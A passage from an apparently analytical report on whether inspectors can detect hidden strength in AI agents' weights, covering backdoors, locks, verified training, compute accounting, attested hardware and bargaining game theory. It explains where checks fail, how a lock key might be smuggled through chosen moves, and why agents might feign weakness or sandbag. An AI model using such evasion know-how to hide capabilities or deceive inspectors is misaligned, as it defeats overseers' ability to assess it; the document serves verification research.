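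Goldwasser and colleagues attribute the weakness to which inputs the defender queries. Noisy versions of x* all lie near x*, and an attacker interested in x* can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Random self-reduction spreads its queries over the entire range of inputs. In a contest between agents, this difference makes no practical difference because the presenter controls its own inputs.

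### Training a fresh copy

An inspector can also replace the suspect model through distillation, which trains a new model with fresh weights to imitate the suspect model's visible answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this on models from which researchers had tried to remove an ability. Some of these models matched the behaviour of an ideal model but still kept the ability in a form that further work could bring out. Distillation removed the ability and preserved the behaviour the researchers wanted.

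An exact lock should give the same result, because the inputs that the new model learns from will almost certainly not contain the key. Without the key, the suspect answers exactly as the weak player alone would, so the new model is exactly what the inspector would have got by imitating an honest weak agent. This argument also works for a signature lock and for an obfuscated model, because it depends only on the answers. With a learned lock, however, traces of the strong player may leak into ordinary answers, and the new model may pick some of them up.

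Distilling a large model takes a lot of computation. Goldwasser and colleagues count a defence as useful only if it takes less work than training a new model from scratch, and distillation may not meet that standard. The copy also learns only what the chosen inputs bring out, so an honest presenter could fairly object that it lacks some of the original's legitimate skill in unusual situations.

A distilled copy might still help with elicitation, as the control that the inspector was missing. It plays at the suspect's visible level and can have the same architecture, but it shouldn't have the hidden skill. If one demonstration raised the suspect's score by 35 points and the copy's by 10, the inspector would have a reason to suspect a learned lock. That reason would be weaker if the suspect had been trained much more broadly than the copy, because broad training makes new skills easier to learn.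 For a lock made with obfuscation, the inspector would have to compare the suspect with a set of honest obfuscated models instead, and that comparison would again show nothing.

All of these cleaning methods change only the copy that the presenter handed over. The presenter can keep the original, with any lock and key intact, and use it in the contest, so the weakness of a cleaned copy is no evidence that the presenter is weak. That weakness matters if the presenter agrees to compete with the cleaned copy instead of the original, but the inspector can rely on the agreement only as far as it can check which weights are running.

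## Checking where the weights came from and whether they are in use

Failed elicitation is good evidence of weakness only if nobody could have edited the presenter's weights. We can't determine this from the weights alone, but we might be able to from evidence about how the presenter produced them.

If an inspector has verified that Train, the honest procedure, produced the weights, it doesn't need a test that could expose a backdoor. The model is then one draw from the honest baseline, and anything true of nearly all models from that baseline is probably true of this one. Suppose 300 honest runs of the same procedure had all stayed below 20 wins in 100, even after thorough elicitation. The inspector could then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 100 reaches 20 wins, which gives it a ceiling that it could not get from the weights. Nobody will train 300 large models for this,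 so in practice the inspector would have to rely on a few runs, or on smaller models trained the same way, and set the ceiling higher to be safe.

### Agreeing on the recipe

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proposes verified delegation as a defence. The two sides fix the training algorithm and the data in advance, and the trainer must then convince the other side that it ran the algorithm correctly. A trainer that did anything else would fail the check with high probability. This blocks every lock that somebody has to write into the weights, such as the signature lock, the transformer circuits of Draguns and colleagues, or a strong player hidden by obfuscation, because ordinary training produces none of them.

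Fixing the data takes little computation, but the presenter has to disclose the data, which may be its main trade secret. The inspector must then search the data for anything that would teach the model a lock. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that this material may be a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

Verified delegation works best for somebody like the bank, if it knows exactly how it wants its model trained and lacks only the computers. The 2022 paper describes the problem as considerably harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, and leaves that case to future work. A presenter in a bargain is nearly always in that position, because it or its developer chose the architecture, the training data and the order of the data long before the inspection. The inspector could receive a flawless proof that the presenter followed a training procedure and still not know why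 the procedure includes a frozen random layer or 160 odd-looking lists of numbers. The inspector could accept only published methods, but then agents trained with better, unpublished methods could prove nothing about themselves.

Because the presenter already exists, the inspector also depends on records from the time of training. A **hash function** makes such records hard to rewrite by turning a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its dataset before training commits itself to that data without revealing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a verified run in which the developer would publish commitments of this kind to the dataset, the starting weights, the settings and the final weights,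 together with a proof of the run and the seed for any publicly checkable sampling.

### Supplying the randomness

A presenter that follows the recipe exactly can still plant a backdoor by choosing the random numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* lists three remedies. The inspector can supply the numbers, the presenter can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one server is honest.

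If the inspector supplies the numbers, it could plant its own secret and gain some control over its rival's outputs. A joint coin toss protects both sides. A simple two-party version has four steps.

1. The presenter picks a random string *a* of 256 bits and sends the inspector only its hash.
2. The inspector picks its own random string *b* and sends it openly.
3. The presenter reveals *a*, and the inspector checks that it matches the hash.
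4. Both compare *a* and *b* bit by bit, and write 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

With four-bit strings, for example, *a* = 1011 and *b* = 0110 would give the seed 1101. Neither side can adjust its string to suit the other's, because the presenter has already sent the hash of *a*, and the strings used in practice are too long for the inspector to find *a* from its hash by trying every possibility. The seed is therefore random as long as at least one side picks its string at random. A public procedure then expands the seed into all the numbers that training needs.

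The presenter learns the seed first. If it dislikes the seed, it can claim a technical fault and ask for another toss, and with ten tosses it could take the best of ten seeds. The inspector should therefore treat a refusal to reveal *a* as a failed inspection.

The toss uses almost no computation, and it blocks the Fourier-feature backdoor, the ReLU backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues. Honest first layers also contain the sign patterns that the last backdoor uses, but if learning with errors is hard, a presenter that hasn't planted one can't find any. The toss has to happen before training starts, and it doesn't protect against edits made after training.

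For a run that is already over, the inspector can check a seed that the trainer derived from the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the trainer hash every training example, string the hashes together with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hash the result:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), free number).

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Honest developers can change the free number to repeat an experiment with a different seed. A dishonest developer can try billions of seeds, and get still more by changing a comma in the data, but would practically never find the special patterns that the Fourier-feature backdoor requires. This argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. The method also fails for reinforcement learning, including agents that learn to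 play by playing, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can hash them beforehand.

### Checking that the run took place

Even after recording the algorithm, data and seed, the presenter could hand over weights from a different run and invent the training history. In the crudest forgery, the presenter claims that the final weights were the random starting point, so no training was needed. In another, it makes up training examples that push the weights towards a chosen target. The seed of Choi and colleagues blocks both, because the presenter has to fix its data before it can know the starting weights or the order in which the data will be used. The inspector must still check that the intermediate steps happened.

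The strongest check is a cryptographic proof of training. The presenter's computers produce a string along with the weights, and the inspector can verify it quickly. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid string if any step of the calculation was wrong. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights or the data. Such a proof would expose an edit to even a single weight, so it is the natural defense against the signature lock.

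Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with about 10 million weights. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained is twelve times larger and took 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps would take 184 days even at Kaizen's speed for the smaller network. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite another system that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, but still consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

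Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something easier, the score that a given set of weights obtains on a test. The presenter commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test material, then proves the score. The length of the training run no longer matters. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but they added up timings for the separate operations rather than timing a complete proof. The presenter doesn't have to hand over its weights. Such a proof shows the inspector that the model can score at least this well, but doesn't rule out a higher score.

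#### Re-running part of the training

An inspector can also repeat some of the training steps itself. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. It then publishes a hash that commits it to all of these records. After that, a public source of randomness selects the segments the inspector will re-run, so the trainer can't do honest work only on the segments it expects to be checked.

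If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks miss every false segment is about (1 − f)ᵏ. If one segment in ten is false, 30 checks will find at least one false segment about 96 per cent of the time. If a run has 1,000 segments and only one is false, 30 checks will find it only 3 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires 950 checks.

A presenter may need only one false segment, because it could train a strong player in secret and splice it into the recorded run in one step. Choi and colleagues tested a similar forgery, in which a transcript switches from one training run to another. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, so an inspector would know which segment to re-run. A forger can spread the jump over several invented checkpoints, but these failed a further test. A language model does unusually well on text it has just trained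 on, and the invented checkpoints did not do unusually well on the text they had supposedly just seen. If the inspector samples 1 per cent of the data, the new statistical tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run.

These tests are weaker against small changes. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent of extra data to one segment, the memory test did not detect it, although the weights moved suspiciously far and re-running the segment exposed the addition. They acknowledge that the protocol can't yet detect backdoors that require only a few examples or a slight edit to the weights. An inspector using the protocol would probably catch a spliced-in player with billions of weights, but could easily miss a learned password.

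Rounding makes small edits even harder to catch. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, so an honest re-run ends near the recorded weights but not exactly on them. The inspector must allow for this difference, which leaves room for a slight edit.

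Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this tolerance by forcing every kind of chip to add in the same order. Anyone can repeat any step of their model's training on an ordinary computer and should get the same bits. For fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact matches on all 2,100 steps it tested with models of 7 to 14 billion weights. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed.

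Exact replay exposes any false step that somebody checks, but checking every step takes at least as much work as the training did. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn suggest dividing the steps among many volunteers. A rival in a high-stakes bargain would have to trust those volunteers or repeat the whole run itself.

Liu and Sharma reduce the work in another way. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random 1 per cent of the updates during training. The practical version depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. They assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but a presenter trying to win a contest has a strong reason to attack the program.

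The costs of these systems differ widely. The figures for Kaizen and for ZKAudit, a similar system, come from Liang and colleagues.

| System | Size of model | What an inspector can check | Cost to the trainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million weights | Proof of each training step | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | Proof of each training step | 882 seconds per step |
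| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | Proof of a test score only | 41 to 59 seconds per test (estimated) |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Re-runs of 1 per cent of steps | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Exact re-run of any step | About 5 times the training time |

All of these models are far smaller than the leading agents of 2026. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, so some researchers think full proofs are within reach. For now, an inspector facing a large presenter can expect sampled checks at best.

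Even a perfect proof that a model's training was ordinary would not rule out hidden strength, because ordinary training might produce a model that deliberately underperforms. In that case, the inspector would have to rely on elicitation to find that strength.

### Counting the computing power

A coarser check is to estimate how much computation the presenter could have done. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. States can also learn something from outside, for instance by watching one another's investment in chips and electricity supply.

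Suppose the presenter trained for 30 days in a data centre with 1,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and inspectors have confirmed the number of chips and the duration. At full speed, the site could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The presenter says it used 10²⁴, which means the chips ran at about 40 per cent of their maximum. That is normal, since Donaghy and colleagues measured 40.5 per cent for standard software on a single machine. The site could not have performed a run ten times larger, because 10²⁵ operations is nearly four times its maximum for the 30 days.

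The same record would prove less if the presenter had used software that allows exact replay. With such software, Donaghy and colleagues' chips ran at about 5 per cent of their maximum. A presenter that reports 5 per cent could have done up to twenty times as much computation as it admits, so the inspector couldn't rule out a run ten times larger from the number of chips and days. The inspector would have to time the declared software on the same chips to confirm that it is that slow.

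To infer the presenter's strength from computation, the inspector needs to know how strong an agent a given amount of computation can produce. Suppose agents trained by known methods win 30 games in 100 against the inspector after 10²⁴ operations and 60 after 10²⁵. The site's 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations would then limit the presenter to fewer than 60 wins only if its developer's method is less than about four times as efficient as the known ones. With a method four times as efficient, those operations would be equivalent to slightly more than 10²⁵ by the known methods, and the presenter could win 60 games. The compute record contains no evidence about how efficient the developer's method is.

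The possible size of such an advantage is disputed. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve fast enough to sharply raise what a fixed amount of computation can achieve. They chose this deliberately pessimistic assumption so that their proposals would still work if it came true, not as a forecast. An inspector that knows the presenter's methods in detail could assume a smaller advantage, but a presenter with an unusually efficient method has the most to gain from keeping it secret.

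The record could understate the agent's strength for other reasons. The presenter may have started from a strong model that somebody else trained, in which case the 30 days cover only the last stage of training. The commitment to the starting weights helps here, because weights drawn at random from an agreed seed contain no ability from earlier training. The presenter may also have used all its computation to train for this one contest, which could make the agent play better than a generalist trained with ten times as much. Or the presenter may have trained the agent at several small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

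Compute accounting does have one advantage over the other checks. Its bound, like the bound from the model's size, applies to obfuscated weights as much as to readable ones, however the presenter has hidden its strength.

### Showing which weights are running

All of this evidence is about the weights the inspector holds. A presenter could keep perfect records of an honest training run that produced a weak model, hand over those weights, and enter a different model in the contest. It could also run the weak model with better tools, or with a key it stores elsewhere. Tools alone can make a large difference, as Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo.

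Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical. If the presenter published a hash of its weights last month, the inspector can confirm that it received the same weights, but not that the presenter's machines are running them.

Attested hardware can show that a particular machine loaded the file. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. The chip hashes the program and weights it loads, then signs the hash so that others can check it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how a related industry standard, confidential computing, lets one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a check in which each side kept its own data private.

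The guarantee holds only while the signing key stays inside the chip and the manufacturer is honest. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power. A presenter that owns its chips can take them apart, so an inspector should treat the presenter as a serious attacker too.

Attestation also proves only that certain weights ran on a certain chip, so it can't rule out computation on other hardware. To do that, the inspector needs to know about all the hardware the presenter can use. This is the same compute accounting problem that arises for training, applied to the contest.

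For the most sensitive cases, Harack proposes combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The presenter computes on its own hardware, which produces commitments to everything it processes. The presenter later brings the data to the neutral centre, where the commitments show whether they are the same data the hardware processed. An agreed program then tests the data, and only the verdict leaves the building. The inspector can also keep its tests secret so that the presenter can't prepare for them.

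Another proposed design monitors the traffic leaving a working data centre. An optical splitter on every outgoing cable, a piece of glass with no electronics, sends a copy of the traffic to the inspector's computer inside the building. That computer may release only hashes. The inspector then picks outputs at random, and the operator has to reproduce each one in a sealed room from the declared weights and inputs. An output that came from a stronger model, or from the declared model with help, would not match. The design is at an early stage and covers only outputs that leave through the monitored cables.

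Supervision of this kind could make hidden strength harmless without detecting it, because a lock opens only if the key reaches the model's input. Suppose the supervised site lets only the presented weights choose the moves, and builds each input from the public state of the game in a fixed format. The input then has no free field for a password or a signature, so even an obfuscated model would have to play at its visible level. If the presenter's operators could still choose some of the moves, they might encode the key in those moves. A free choice among 20 moves conveys about 4.3 bits, so 30 moves would be enough for a 128-bit key, though the agent would have to avoid losing while those moves were chosen to encode the key rather than to play well. Whether a lock could accept a key in that form depends on its design, but a careful inspector would not let the operators choose any moves.

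This works when the whole contest takes place inside the supervised site. A price war or an attack on a computer network happens elsewhere, where the presenter controls its own inputs. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They expected verification to remain limited even then for AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret.

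## What an inspection result is worth in bargaining

Most contests will take place outside a supervised site, so an inspector will usually have to bargain using a report that leaves some doubt. The report is useful only if it could change what the inspector does, such as raising an offer or calling off an attack. Because the presenter chose what to hand over, the inspector also has to consider what an agent with something to hide would have handed over.

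### Why silence can give a presenter away

Economists' standard analysis of evidence that cannot be false goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. In their models, an informed party, such as a seller, can prove as much or as little as it likes, but only things that are true. It ends up revealing everything, a result called **unraveling**.

Suppose a presenter is equally likely to be able to win 30, 50 or 70 games in 100, and the inspector concedes more the stronger it believes the presenter to be. If every presenter stayed silent, the inspector would expect 50 wins, so a presenter that can win 70 does better by proving it. Once all such presenters do so, the inspector expects a silent presenter to win 40 on average, since it can win either 30 or 50. A presenter that can win 50 then gains by proving that too. Only presenters that can win 30 stay silent, so the inspector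 can infer their strength from their silence.

This reasoning can fail because, as Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) explain in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, it needs a receiver who responds to every small improvement in what she believes. In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer takes the seller's full bundle only if she expects quality of at least ¾. If the seller earns nothing from smaller sales, it can prove that quality is above ½ and reveal nothing more. The buyer then expects exactly ¾ and takes the bundle, so a product of quality 0.55 sells as well as the best one.

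The sender must also gain from telling the whole truth. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a buyer who could prove to a monopolist exactly how much she values a product. The monopolist would charge her that amount, so she has no reason to prove it.

Bargains over weights can violate both conditions. An inspector often has only a few options, such as attacking or holding back, and an inspector that makes a final offer can keep everything saved by avoiding a conflict.

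### Disclosure with conditions attached

Proving strength can also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. But inspectors sent to assess the army would also learn where the weak point is, so a strong Country 2 may refuse the inspection. If Country 1 thinks strong armies are rare, it then offers too little, and the two fight. Handing over its weights exposes an agent in a similar way, because an inspector with a copy can rehearse against it any number of times.

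As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that fixes in advance what a player will do and what it will reveal, depending on the devices that the other players submit. In a two-player version, a player's device checks whether the other side has submitted the same device. If so, it reveals its owner's private information and carries out the agreed settlement. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. Country 2 can then open its army to inspection knowing that Country 1 has already bound itself not to exploit the weak point.

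Their main theorem is a folk theorem, the game theorists' name for a result that describes every outcome that self-interested players could sustain. With these devices, a set of payoffs can be an equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Some joint plan of action, possibly using a shared random signal, would produce it.
- Every player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own information from it.

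Such payoffs are stable because a player that submits a different device faces the punishment, which by the second condition leaves it no better off. The theorem covers every efficient outcome that meets the second condition, including settlements that avoid war.

In earlier work by Forges, players could not prove their private information, so the result also required incentive compatibility, meaning that no player would gain by lying about itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because the information their players reveal cannot be false.

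They also describe a program that serves the same purpose as such a device but doesn't require the other program to be an exact copy of itself. It simulates the other program to see how that program would treat it. With a small probability ε, it instead discloses and cooperates unconditionally, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. A player that deviates can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

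DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, in practice, a player has to show that the code it shared really governs its behaviour, and that a rival may read private information from that code without disclosing its own. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other but report only what both devices allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. Reading a rival's code also does not guarantee good faith. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs both cooperated and deceived each other.

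The theorem assumes that a player's disclosure, which is a set of possible types such as "strong" or "weak or strong", contains the player's true type. Hidden strength can violate this assumption. The sealed box protects secrets but does not prevent the violation, because a copy inside the box cannot find hidden strength any better than an inspector outside.

### Evidence that shows only a floor

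If strength can be hidden undetectably, weak-looking weights prove nothing about the presenter's strength, because a strong presenter could show them too. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that every player can at least disclose its exact type, but here only a strong presenter can do so, by winning. With more levels of strength, a presenter can prove only that it is at least a certain strength. For example, weights that win 50 games in 100 prove that the presenter can win 50 or more.

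The condition that DiGiovanni and Clifton dropped therefore applies again when a strong presenter can pass for weak. Any settlement has to leave a strong presenter at least as well off as it would be if it passed for weak, or the presenter will hide its strength. The settlement does not have to guard against weak presenters that claim to be strong, because the inspector can ask them for a demonstration. This follows from DiGiovanni and Clifton's framework, although they do not consider evidence of this kind.

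Unraveling also works only when presenters want to look strong. The stronger two types can then prove that they can win at least 70 or 50 games, and the inspector can infer that a presenter that proves neither can win only 30. When presenters want to look weak, the one that can win only 30 games can't prove that 30 is its limit, because all three types could produce the same evidence. The inspector therefore still expects 50 wins from any presenter that looks weak, which hurts the weakest one because it is treated as stronger than it is.

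Ali and colleagues list other reasons unraveling can fail, such as the cost of disclosing and receivers who draw no conclusion from silence. The reason closest to this case comes from Dye, who in 1985 considered a receiver that does not know whether the sender has any evidence, so silence may just mean the sender has nothing to show. Undetectable hiding is an extreme version of this, in which the inspector knows that no weak presenter can prove its weakness from the weights.

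Training records help some presenters. Suppose three presenters in ten are strong, and half of the weak ones have verified records that establish a ceiling on their strength. Once those come forward, the share of strong presenters among the rest rises from 30 per cent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46 per cent. An honest weak agent without records therefore looks more suspicious than it would if no agent could prove its weakness.

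### A presenter that wants to look strong

An inspection result's effect on a bargain depends on whether the presenter wants to be judged strong or weak. For example, two sides might dispute a prize worth 1. A strong presenter would win a war for it with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong presenter and 0.2 to a weak one.

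The inspector makes a single offer. If it offers 0.6, either type accepts and the inspector keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak presenter accepts and the inspector keeps 0.8, but a strong one fights, and the inspector gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When the presenter is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth

0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q

to the inspector. This is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 2/3. At q = 0.5, the inspector therefore gambles on the low offer, which is worth 0.5 to it, and half the time the gamble ends in a war that destroys 0.2 of the prize.

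A strong presenter can prevent that war by winning some test games, after which the inspector offers it 0.6 and it accepts. A weak presenter can't copy this demonstration, so the inspector offers 0.2 to anyone who doesn't give one. The inspector now expects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is better than gambling.

However, the strong presenter gets 0.6 whether it demonstrates its strength or fights, so it gains nothing by demonstrating. The inspector can change this by promising 0.65 to any presenter that proves itself strong. That leaves the inspector 0.35, which is still more than the 0.2 it would get from a war. But once the inspector has seen the demonstration, it would rather go back to offering 0.6, so the promise has to be binding. The devices of DiGiovanni and Clifton would make it binding.

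If more than two thirds of presenters are strong, nobody needs to prove anything, because the inspector offers 0.6 to everyone, including weak presenters. Shishkin and colleagues describe this withholding, which does not cause a war here.

Hidden strength does little harm in this game. A strong presenter that conceals its ability receives an offer of 0.2, refuses it, and fights for the 0.6 it could have had in peace. The inspector doesn't need the presenter's weights either, since the kind of test-score proof that Liang and colleagues developed would establish the floor. The presenter may insist on giving such a proof instead of its weights. If studying the weights would cut its chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.55, war would then be worth only 0.45 to it, and an inspector free to choose its offer would offer no more than that, so the presenter would fight rather than hand over its weights.

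### A presenter that wants to look weak

In the second game, the inspector fears that a rival will become dangerous and must decide whether to attack it now, with no prize to divide. If the inspector attacks, it loses 10. If it holds back, it loses 50 against a strong rival and nothing against a weak one. Its average loss from holding back is 50q, where q is the probability that the rival is strong, so it attacks when q is above 0.2. It starts out believing that q is 0.3, so without further evidence it attacks.

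The rival offers its weights for inspection. Suppose the inspection finds hidden strength, where there is any, with probability d, and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a rival with a clean report is strong with probability

0.3(1 − d) / [0.3(1 − d) + 0.7].

This falls to 0.2 when d = 5/12, so a clean report prevents the attack only if d is at least 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

| Chance of finding hidden strength | Chance that a rival with a clean report is strong | What the inspector does after a clean report | Inspector's average cost |
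| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | Attacks | 10 |
| 25% | 24% | Attacks | 10 |
| 42% | 20% | Either | 10 |
| 60% | 15% | Holds back | 7.8 |
| 90% | 4% | Holds back | 4.2 |
| 100% | 0% | Holds back | 3 |

An inspection that finds a quarter of all hidden strength is a real scientific achievement, but it has no value in this bargain because the inspector attacks regardless of the result. Above the threshold, the inspector's loss is 15 − 12d, which falls steadily as d rises. At that threshold, a weak rival goes abruptly from certain attack to safety.

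The threshold for d depends on the inspector's starting belief. If the inspector thought half of all such rivals were strong, a clean report would save a weak one only if d were at least 75 per cent. If the inspector thought only a quarter were strong, a d of 25 per cent would be enough.

If hiding is undetectable, d is close to zero for an inspection without false alarms. The inspector could flag 40 per cent of strong rivals only by also flagging about 40 per cent of weak ones, so its belief that a rival is strong would stay at 0.3 whether or not the rival was flagged. It therefore attacks every weak-looking rival, and seven in ten of them were telling the truth about being weak.

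A clean report is reassuring only if the inspection flags strong rivals more often than weak ones, so false alarms matter as much as missed cases. In the auditing games of Taylor and colleagues, the inspectors' final judgments flagged one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three honest models. Taken at face value, these few cases imply that an inspector who starts with a 30 per cent chance that a rival is strong should raise it to 39 per cent if the rival passes and lower it to 24 per cent if it fails.

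Even a perfect inspection result would stay accurate for only a limited time. Goldstein lists reasons why AI systems' abilities may rise suddenly, including self-improvement. In this game, the inspector attacks even a rival that is currently weak if that rival has more than a 20 per cent chance of becoming strong before the inspector can react.

### When the rival chooses whether to become strong

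The starting belief of 0.3 need not stay fixed, because a rival can choose whether to acquire strength. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies states that can invest in weapons large enough to shift the balance of power. If an adversary can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it, and peace prevails. If the adversary can't see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

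Good inspection can therefore prevent hidden strength as well as find it, which makes suspicious evidence harder to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, which draws on disputes over Soviet compliance with arms agreements, points out that an inspecting side with a better system can trust such evidence more, but should also be more sceptical that the other side is cheating.

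The second effect can outweigh the first, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a poor inspection catches half of the rivals that hide strength and wrongly flags 5 per cent of weak rivals. If 30 per cent of rivals are hiding strength, 81 per cent of alarms are correct. A better inspection catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags only 3 per cent, and it deters so many rivals that just 2 per cent still hide strength. Only 39 per cent of its alarms are correct, so a rule that punishes every alarm would mostly punish honest rivals, even though the inspection is much better.

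Doubt about its strength can also protect a weak agent. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction can refuse inspection, leaving a big power unsure whether it has them. This ambiguity substitutes for the weapons, so it reduces the small power's incentive to acquire them, but it also hides information and can lead to harmful mistakes. A weak agent that hopes to deter an attack this way would not want an inspection that proved its weakness, even if one existed.

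### Why a strong agent would pretend to be weak

In the dispute over the prize, hiding brought a strong presenter no benefit because its chance of winning did not depend on what the inspector believed. In a real fight, the chance of winning often depends on what the opponent believes. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts with China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to keep United Nations forces from reaching its border, and a visible mobilisation might have stopped them. Instead it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. They marched along mountain roads and hid by day, and officers were authorised to shoot anyone who moved when aircraft appeared. In November, the American command still estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", and it launched an offensive that the Chinese defeated.

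American officials had looked for the costly steps that a determined opponent would take, such as preparing Beijing for air raids, and had found none. They took this as evidence that China was not serious.

In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. The other side accepts the demand or fights, and before fighting it can spend resources to mobilise extra forces. Mobilising is worthwhile against a strong opponent but not against a weak one. The strong side therefore wants to look strong to get a good settlement, but if war comes it wants to have looked weak, so that the other side won't have mobilised.

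The following numbers are an illustration that fits his assumptions. A strong side wins with probability 0.8 against an unprepared opponent and 0.6 against a prepared one. For a weak side the figures are 0.3 and 0.25. War costs each side 0.1, and mobilising costs another 0.1. The opponent gains 0.2 by mobilising against a strong side and 0.05 against a weak one, so it mobilises when the probability of strength exceeds

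(0.1 − 0.05) / (0.2 − 0.05) = 1/3.

Suppose the opponent initially thinks the two types are equally likely. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers most plausible, a weak side always makes a modest demand, here about 0.57 of the prize, and the opponent accepts. A strong side makes the same demand half the time and demands 0.8 the other half. The opponent refuses the larger demand 78 per cent of the time and fights fully prepared. A strong side does equally well on average with either demand. After a modest demand, the opponent puts the probability that it faces a strong side at exactly one third, just too low to justify mobilising.

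An agent could pair a modest demand with weak-looking weights, and an inspector that found nothing in them would be in the same position as the American command. In the example, the opponent accepts the modest demand. Slantchev shows that if a strong side would rather fight even a prepared opponent than have its modest demand accepted, it will make that demand only if there is some chance of refusal, because it wants the advantage of surprise.

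He finds, counterintuitively, that a strong side feigns weakness less often when surprise becomes more valuable to it, because an opponent with more to lose from surprise takes precautions on slighter suspicion. If the strong side's chance of winning against an unprepared opponent rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the opponent mobilises as soon as the probability that it faces a strong side exceeds 0.2, and a strong side then feigns weakness only a quarter of the time. By the same logic, agents have most reason to hide strength from rivals who find precautions burdensome.

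A weak side can benefit when strong sides pretend to be weak. It can get 0.57 if it might be a strong side in disguise, but no more than 0.40 if the opponent can always tell the types apart. Slantchev applies this to democracies, whose open politics make it hard for a leader to hide a lack of resolve. An agent whose weights anyone could read reliably would have the same handicap. A weak presenter would therefore avoid a reliable inspection if it were bargaining over a prize on these terms, but welcome one if it feared a preventive attack.

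Slantchev extends the argument to secret defensive alliances. A secret alliance can't deter an attack, but it also gives the attacker no reason to arm or look for allies. Hidden strength in an agent's weights would work the same way if the agent expected to fight.

### What the inspection itself gives away

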